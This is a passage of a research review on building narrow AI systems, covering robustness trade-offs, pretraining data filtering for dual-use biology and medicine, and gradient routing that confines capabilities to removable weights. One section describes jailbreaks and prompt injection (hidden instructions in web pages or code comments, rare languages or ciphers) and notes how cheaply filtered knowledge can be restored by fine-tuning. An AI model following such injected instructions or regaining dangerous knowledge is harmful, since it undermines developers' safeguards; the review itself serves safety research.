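The exact bound is much weaker than these estimates. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) works out the constants and divides the square root by 512. For a network with 60,000 weights on MNIST, this lowers the guaranteed minimum from 28 to less than 0.06, which even a very smooth function exceeds. The theorem shows how the required size grows with n and d, but not how many weights a particular task needs.

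The law also doesn't limit the range of a network's abilities. A developer could satisfy it with an enormous network that only reads digits. It does rule out making a small, narrow system by training a large robust network and then teaching a small one to copy it. Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network, so the small copy could not fit the same noisy data and also be smooth. But the law applies only to networks that fit their data below the noise level, and a developer can avoid this by stopping training earlier. A language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times may never reach that level.

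### When more information makes a system less robust

Some knowledge makes a system more accurate but easier to fool. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier must guess whether a label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of the other d features is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

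With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The average then has the right sign about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, which would take a change of 2.

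Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

δp / (1 − p)

Here δ is the share of ordinary mistakes. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

The cap can be derived by counting 1,000 examples. The strong feature is right in 950 of them and wrong in 50, where it usually clashes with the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50. The attack reverses the weak features everywhere, which makes the other 950 examples look like clashes. The classifier will follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these (10 in 50), and so gets at most 190 right. In the remaining 50, all the features now point the wrong way. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the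 time with or without the attack.

In this task, a system becomes robust by ignoring most of the information available to it. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the claim, and it suits a developer who wants a narrow system and can accept 95% accuracy. There was some evidence of a similar pattern in real classifiers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy was about a third the size of the change needed at 60%.

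Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images differ from the artificial task because images of different classes are far apart. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the usual size of an attack with the smallest distance between training images of different classes.

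| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

With a handful of duplicate or very noisy images left out, Yang and colleagues found that the distance between classes in every collection is more than twice the attack size, so an attacked image is always closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be perfectly accurate even under attack. They conclude that the trade-off comes from existing training methods and isn't inherent.

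Their classifier is defined using every image that could belong to each class, but a real one is trained on only a sample. The result therefore proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these images, but not that anyone can train it. In their experiments, the methods that produced the most robust networks also produced networks that performed much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even where a perfect classifier exists, an ordinary network may get its accuracy from brittle features and lose some of it when trained not to use them.

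The two results are compatible because the artificial classes overlap and the real ones mostly don't. Robustness doesn't depend on knowledge of other subjects in either result, which is what matters for narrow AI. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier needs only very thorough knowledge of its own classes.

### Whether a model must know bad material to handle it

A more practical worry is that a model without knowledge of harmful material will handle it badly when a user brings it up. Studies of toxic language, such as insults and hate speech, provide some support. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers selecting pretraining data may have to choose between a model that is good at identifying toxic text and one that produces less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of pretraining data choices but couldn't eliminate them.

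*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on data with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at classifying toxic text, and their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but this was easier to reduce after pretraining. The result complicates the case for removing toxic text from training data, although too much of it could make toxicity harder to steer.

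Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the reverse for a field of knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with 1.8 billion weights on data with medical content filtered out. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions from the public and answer ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of both. Claude Sonnet 4 was used to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

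The outcome depended on how the researchers had filtered the data:

- Replacing individual medical tokens with a blank marker worked best. These models refused medical questions twice as often as models trained on unfiltered data, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests.
- When the models could still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them, they refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered models.
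- Removing whole documents worked badly. These models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between medicine and toxicity to what the model has to recognise. A model without medical training can learn to refuse anything that contains unfamiliar words. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way because most of its words also appear in harmless text. A model that has seen little toxic text has learned these words but not how people use them to hurt others.

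They supported this explanation by testing simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations. With filtered models, the classifiers were only slightly worse at separating medical tokens from others, and the gap shrank as models grew. But they were clearly worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. This means a filtered model can detect that a subject is unfamiliar without being able to distinguish its subfields well.

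Filtering suits blanket refusals but not fine distinctions. A developer could train a filtered assistant to refuse every question about exploits, but it would have trouble answering a security class while refusing an attacker, or recognising a new kind of flaw in a customer's code. A filtered content moderation model would have similar trouble telling abuse from a quotation of abuse. These tasks require knowledge of the harmful material, whereas blanket refusal may require only that the model detect an unfamiliar topic.

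The refusal result is also limited because the models were small by current standards and the test used ordinary questions, not attempts to trick the models into answering. The poor results with document filtering also show that missing knowledge isn't enough by itself. Perhaps the medical words remaining in other documents made the familiar and the unfamiliar harder to distinguish, although Rathi and Radford didn't test this.

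### Whether more capable systems resist attack better

Evidence from image classifiers is against a simple link between general ability and resistance to attacks, which would give developers a reason to prefer a broad system even for a narrow task. Among the 18 ImageNet models, the more accurate ones were less robust. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in a version of their artificial task, ordinary training gives a simple linear classifier more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data. Training the same kind of classifier on attacked examples raises its accuracy under attack to p, the reliability of the strong feature.

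Training against attacks isn't always enough to make a network robust. In the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss, the smallest networks trained this way still did no better than guessing under attack, but the same training worked on large enough networks. Bubeck and Sellke report that other experiments consistently found that size helps robustness much more than ordinary accuracy. For image classifiers, size and targeted training seem to work together, and a network with only one of them can fail completely. None of these networks needed to learn a second subject to become robust.

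Language models also face jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model answers despite its training to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a comment in a program. General ability could help a model notice that the hidden instructions have nothing to do with its task. It could also make the model easier to attack, because a more capable model can follow instructions that a weaker one wouldn't understand, such as those written in a rare language or a simple cipher.

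General ability has not eliminated jailbreaks. Rathi and Radford cite studies from 2023 onwards in which attackers got around refusal training with jailbreaks or fine-tuning, and others in which jailbreaks that took few resources also defeated the separate filters that companies place around their models. Anthropic relies on such filters for its most capable public models, which suggests that it doesn't trust the models to resist attacks on their own. But its reliance on filters is weak evidence about whether models resist attacks better as they become more capable, because a model can become harder to attack and still not be safe enough to release without filters.

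Comparing one year's commercial models with the next year's can't show what caused any improvement in robustness, because companies make their models more capable and train them against known attacks at the same time. They may also add filters that stop attacks before they reach the model. To test the effect of scale fairly, researchers would give models of different sizes the same pretraining data and the same training against attacks, then try new attacks on all of them without filters. To test the effect of training against attacks, they would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had received that training.

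To test whether breadth matters, researchers would have to hold size and attack training constant and vary only the range of subjects in the pretraining data, which neither comparison would do. If the narrower models resisted new attacks as well as the broader ones, a developer could make a robust specialist by building a large network and training it against attacks. If they did worse, the developer would have to find out which subjects made the difference and whether the unwanted ones were among them.

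## Leaving unwanted knowledge out of the training data

If a developer knows which subject is unwanted, the obvious approach is to remove it from the training data, which researchers call data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on dual-use biology, using fairly harmless facts as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their proxy because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have real dangerous abilities.

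### How a filter works

The developer first has to decide which topics the unwanted subject includes. Rathi and Radford counted neurology, virology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, mostly to match the exams they would use as tests. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of the unwanted subject from WMDP, a collection of questions on hazardous knowledge. Its creators had also gathered 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted biology and 66,360 on ordinary biology.

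The developer then needs labelled examples. The WMDP papers already had labels, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam. So O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in such forms, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web documents. Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool researchers used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, and selected 600 directions that concerned medicine. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these directions were unusually active on it. They also counted a token next to a medical one if any of the directions was active on it, so that the labels would cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

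Labelling a whole corpus this way would be too expensive, so the developer uses the labelled examples to train a small classifier that scores each document or token from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unwanted. Rathi and Radford's classifier reads the text in both directions because the meaning of a word like "virus", which can refer to medicine or to computers, depends on context. O'Brien and colleagues first searched documents for 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from the unwanted papers, and only documents with at least two of these terms went on to their classifier. About 92% of documents never reached it, and the procedure added less than 1% to the computation for training.

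Finally, the developer sets a threshold, removes everything that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents about programming. Of these, 1,000 explain attacks, and 2,000 of the useful ones explain how to repair security flaws. An imaginary classifier might give these results:

| Threshold | Attack documents removed | Attack documents missed | Useful documents lost | Repair documents among those lost |
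|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 1,700 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 90 attack documents, but also another 9,000 useful ones. The developer still keeps 90% of the useful text but loses 85% of the documents about repairs, because these are the most similar to the documents about attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. They set their threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removed even documents that the classifier rated very unlikely to be unwanted. In the final stage of pretraining, this removed about 5% of the documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, or about 9%. In a test that included web documents, the word search flagged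 98% of the unwanted documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A low threshold for removing text can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

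### The effect on biology and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same architecture and differed in how the researchers filtered their training data. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered data to reach the same number of tokens.

WMDP's biology questions can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The table gives the accuracy of three models in per cent.

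| Filter | Unwanted biology, multiple choice | Unwanted biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Word search throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word search, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice test, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. That remaining lead could come from unwanted knowledge that got through the filter, from ordinary biology, or from skill at eliminating wrong options. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and one filtered model by about two points each and left the gap between them unchanged, so the filtered models' lower scores weren't simply due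 to unfamiliarity with the format.

General ability hardly fell. The average rose in the last row, but nearly all of the gain came from one test of predicting the final word of a passage, and it is unclear why removing biology would help with that. The models also had little general ability to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and that model was weaker than others of its size. The results therefore do not rule out that a filter would harm the more advanced skills of a frontier model.

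### Tokens instead of documents

A model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences quoted in its English training documents.

In Rathi and Radford's corpus, only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards about as much other text as medical text, and leaves medical passages in other documents. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering, which removes individual tokens, by training models with 521 million weights and removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than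 those trained with document filtering.

To measure the effect at different sizes, they trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and calculated a compute slowdown. Suppose a developer spends an amount of computation C_filtered on a model with filtered data and then measures its loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with a smaller amount, C_unfiltered. The slowdown is

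C_filtered / C_unfiltered

When the researchers replaced medical tokens in the training data with a blank marker, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a large slowdown can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss. If loss were proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one 19% higher. The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford estimated C_unfiltered from a line through the results of their unfiltered models. Their models span about two orders of magnitude in computation, while 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate seems to extend the line well below the smallest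 model they trained.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, but did not get noticeably worse at the humanities or at science outside biology and medicine. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model with token filtering described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Another gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning.

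Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the wanted subject closest to medicine. This fits the mild version of the claim, that developers can separate capabilities only by losing some wanted ability.

The slowdown grew with model size, which is evidence that separation does not get harder at larger scales. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses. The filter also has to be in place early. When they left it off for the first 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective.

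### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the unwanted biology. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of a subject, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

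These 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model originally. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filter for less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the dataset would be the main obstacle, since creating WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000. That cost would probably stop more individuals than well-funded organisations.

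Any model that can still learn will acquire the filtered knowledge with enough training. The amount of training required shows how hard the subject is to teach, and the model's eventual success doesn't show that the filter merely hid knowledge it already had.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the benefit of filtering depends heavily on how thorough the filter is. They measured how much medical text a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Models with medical tokens removed from their training data needed 13 times as much as models treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Models with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, yet report an advantage of more than ten times over methods applied after pretraining. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and rival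 methods, which may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to catch nearly everything, while Rathi and Radford set their document threshold to balance false alarms against misses.

A developer can also make the omitted material harder for a model to learn later than filtering alone would. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on a corpus without medical text and added occasional steps that raised the loss on such text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a model with a billion weights trained this way then needed more than 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the retained text, but the trade-off improved as the models grew.

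O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they mixed false biology into the training data. Documents with deliberate errors seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real facts, but often raised their scores on tests of the unwanted biology. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Knowledge supplied later

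A filter doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later, such as from a document in the prompt or a web search. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

This matters more for agents that can search the web than for chatbots without tools. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little danger if the information is easy to find, since a person could look it up without help. That is true of a single fact, but a person may still need help to understand a technical paper or combine several. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives companies that run their own models more chances to notice with separate monitoring systems.

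A company could also use this limit to control access, by releasing a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for users it trusts. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. Circuit breaking made filtered models much worse at using supplied passages, but none of the combinations of defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

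### Narrow skills and dual-use text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can find most of its sources. A tendency such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, they say, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. In their tests, models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training than models trained on unfiltered data.

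This comparison leaves out narrow skills, which are neither broad subjects nor tendencies. Building a coding assistant that can repair flaws but not exploit them requires separating two such skills. A word list can find papers on virology because they use words that rarely appear elsewhere. It can't separate repairs from attacks nearly as well, because a good explanation of how to protect a shop's database has to show how a visitor's text can turn into a command. The assistant needs that information to recognise the flaw, but it is also part of the attack. Token filtering can remove smaller pieces of text than document filtering, but it can't help when the same sentence teaches both skills.

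*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, but that doesn't answer the question, because the model still learned from public text about security.

It is also unclear whether a model can develop a dangerous skill from text that a filter correctly classifies as harmless. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text *about* medicine, while an ideal filter would identify text that makes a model *better* at medicine. A passage on statistics might help a model interpret clinical trials without containing any medical terms. In security, ordinary programming manuals could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Near-chance scores in medicine suggest that such text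 didn't help small models much on factual exams, but they are weak evidence about a large model that can work out an attack from its knowledge of how software behaves.

Rathi and Radford think filtering out dual-use information is hard to get right but still safer than relying on current methods applied after pretraining. They suggest that a company could release a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Because early filtering has the largest effect, the company could train the filtered model first and then train it further on the removed material to produce the fully capable one, which costs less than training a second model from scratch.

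### Genomes and proteins

Developers of biological models have filtered the training data of released models. Evo 2, which predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, was trained on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so human viruses were excluded too. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them.

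Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is uncertain how much the filter weakened its dual-use abilities. Other researchers improved some of these abilities by training Evo 2 further on excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned. The evidence is better for ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. It became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

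Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison on ESM-2, another family of protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained models with and without viral proteins and tested how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 in models trained without them. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases. As with medicine, filtering had a larger effect on larger models and almost no effect on knowledge it wasn't meant to remove.

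The effect was uneven, however. Retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's drop in performance at predicting viral sequences, probably because the unfiltered models were best at those. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so chance may explain some of the differences.

These models also provide evidence on whether a capability can come back through permitted data. When the researchers excluded only some viral families, models with 650 million weights became worse mainly at those families, so learning about the others didn't make up for the loss. But some knowledge carried over from non-viral proteins. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for such proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model,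 so it stayed ahead.

Further training on the excluded proteins almost completely restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Most viral protein sequences are public, so a dataset for restoring the ability is much easier to obtain than one like WMDP's. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can suppress a capability selectively but may need to be combined with limits on who can get the model or the data.

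### What developers disclose

Developers of frontier language models have said much less about their filters. Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, report that most do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements up to 2025, including one from Anthropic. None of the statements gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result.

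The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does list what the developers of Beam, a language model, filtered out of its training data: near-duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. They say future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", so this filter apparently didn't target knowledge of weapons or hacking.

Cost may partly explain why so little evidence exists for large models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. O'Brien and colleagues ran all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, and their models were far smaller than frontier models. A company would have to train a second frontier model without the filter to measure the filter's effect directly.

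## Confining a capability to removable weights during training

A model trained on filtered data still learns from whatever the filter misses, and a developer who also wants a version with the dual-use knowledge has to do extra training. Gradient routing could ease both problems. The model trains on all the text, but the developer controls which weights can learn from which parts of it, so that an unwanted capability is concentrated in known weights. Deleting those weights should then remove the capability.

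### Routing the gradient

In the forward pass of each training step, the model computes its predictions. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss through the network to find the gradient for each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes only the backward pass. The developer multiplies the gradient passing back through each connection by a number α, which can be set differently for each token or document. If α is 1 everywhere, training is normal. If α is 0 on a connection for some text, no gradient from that text passes back through the connection, although the model still used it to make its prediction.

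Their simplest test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws the image from it. They trained one on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using lists of 32 numbers and letting the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving half the digits out of training wouldn't have achieved this, because an autoencoder trained on only one group still produced lists from which a network could redraw the other group quite well.

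Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra units to some layers, steered most of the learning from these stories into those units, and deleted the units at the end. When some of the forest stories had no label, this method removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled ones did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text steered into the extra units. When every forest story was labelled, the effect of filtering held up better under further training than the effect of this method.

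The damage was much larger in a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on the unwanted biology from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than at the start on biology, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The biology increase was almost the same when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the measurement, so the deletion had removed more than those words.

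### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, each with attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network of hidden units, which processes the result. In every block, the researchers reserve a few heads and hidden units for the unwanted subject. In their largest model these were one head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 4,096. All the other weights are general. The algorithm treats each piece of text in one of three ways:

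| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normal | Gradients for the general weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | General only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The second row gives the model practice at working without the reserved weights, so that removing them does little damage. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on the same family of methods, warns that if some of the text labelled as wanted is really unwanted, the model learns the harmful capability without the reserved weights, and the capability survives their removal. Shilov and colleagues treated only 10% to 25% of the other text this way and left the rest unlabelled.

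This method differs from the earlier one mainly in the backward pass. Cloud and colleagues blocked the signal partway through the network, which also changed the gradients of weights further back, and some general weights could still learn from the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally, then discard those for the general weights. In their comparison on Wikipedia, a model fully trained with the older method was about as good as a filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training.

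### How unlabelled text reaches the reserved weights

The advantage over filtering depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also trains mainly the reserved weights. They suggest that labelled text creates features in the reserved weights that also help to predict similar unlabelled text. The model would then already predict that text fairly well, leaving little for its other weights to learn. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. The words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed.

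Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

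965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Confining Spanish to removable weights kept leakage between 0.5% and 2%, even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The model's English was slightly worse than a filtered model's. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was about as good as a filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

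The gradient sizes fit the explanation. When the researchers switched off the masks and showed the model new text, Spanish produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the general weights, so the low leakage must depend on more than the size of the updates, perhaps on their direction.

Spanish is an easy case because most of its words never appear in English text. A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, and the labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. The classifier labels whole articles, so an article on medicine could contain a good deal of unlabelled biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

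An ordinary model needed 5% or less of its training to match any of the three treated models on biology, and only 1% to match the one with masking. The table shows how far the treated models fell behind in other subjects, as the percentage of the ordinary model's training that one could cut and still match the treated model. A negative number means the treated model did better.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
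|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% |

The filtered models gained in general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps with other articles in place of the missing ones. Masking reduced general knowledge only slightly, and a company could make up the loss with more computation. The loss in related subjects is harder to judge. Masking removed a little more knowledge of biology than the simple filter did, and much more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of what was lost in those subjects is presumably biology that the researchers wanted to remove, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the figures.

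The removal was about as durable as filtering. To restore the masked model's original biology ability, the researchers had to fine-tune it on 92 million biology tokens. The filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million, and a model treated with an unlearning method needed 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the ability took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training.

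Masking worked less well for a developer who wants to keep a complete version for trusted users. Even with the reserved weights in place, an ordinary model could match the masked model's biology performance with 15% of the training. This was because a few reserved weights had to learn the whole subject without help from changes in the rest of the network. Relaxing the masks greatly improved the complete version and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

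### A module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the network. The output of such a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input. E₁ is the core, a large network that handles general knowledge, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch, either 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. With four modules, N is 5.

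When the model trains on a batch of dual-use text, such as virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the batch, while the general weights, including the core, learn from it with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. On a batch of general text, the core always contributes and learns. A randomly chosen module also contributes and learns with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5, which trains the core to work with or without modules.

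How well the subjects separate depends on how often the core may learn from dual-use text. Roland and colleagues varied this probability from 0 to 1 in a model trained on children's stories. At 0, deleting a module removed its topic most completely, but the model was worst at general stories and the topics they kept. Deletion removed much less of the topic at 1. The model did better at everything when its subjects shared weights, which supports the mild version of the claim, at least for a fixed amount of training.

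Anyone using the finished model can switch each module on or off. One training run with four modules therefore gives 16 combinations, from general knowledge alone to general knowledge with all four subjects. With filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models. Roland and colleagues mainly tested five of the combinations, the core alone and the core with each module on its own. They also switched on all four modules together, which worked well although the model had never trained that way.

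### Reading the compute ratio

The researchers measure performance with a compute ratio, the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. It compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They record how the baseline's loss on a subject falls during training and fit a smooth curve to it. From the curve, they read off how long the baseline needed to reach the loss of the model they are testing:

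compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the model's loss / baseline steps needed to reach its own final loss

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology falls to 2.7 at step 40,000 and 2.5 at step 100,000, when training ends. If a model with its virology module switched off has a loss of 2.7, its compute ratio is 40,000 / 100,000, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it is better.

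In the first test, researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had modules. The table compares the compute ratios when they kept the module for alien encounters and switched off the other three with the ratios for a model trained on filtered data.

| Stories | GRAM | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Retained topic (alien encounters) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
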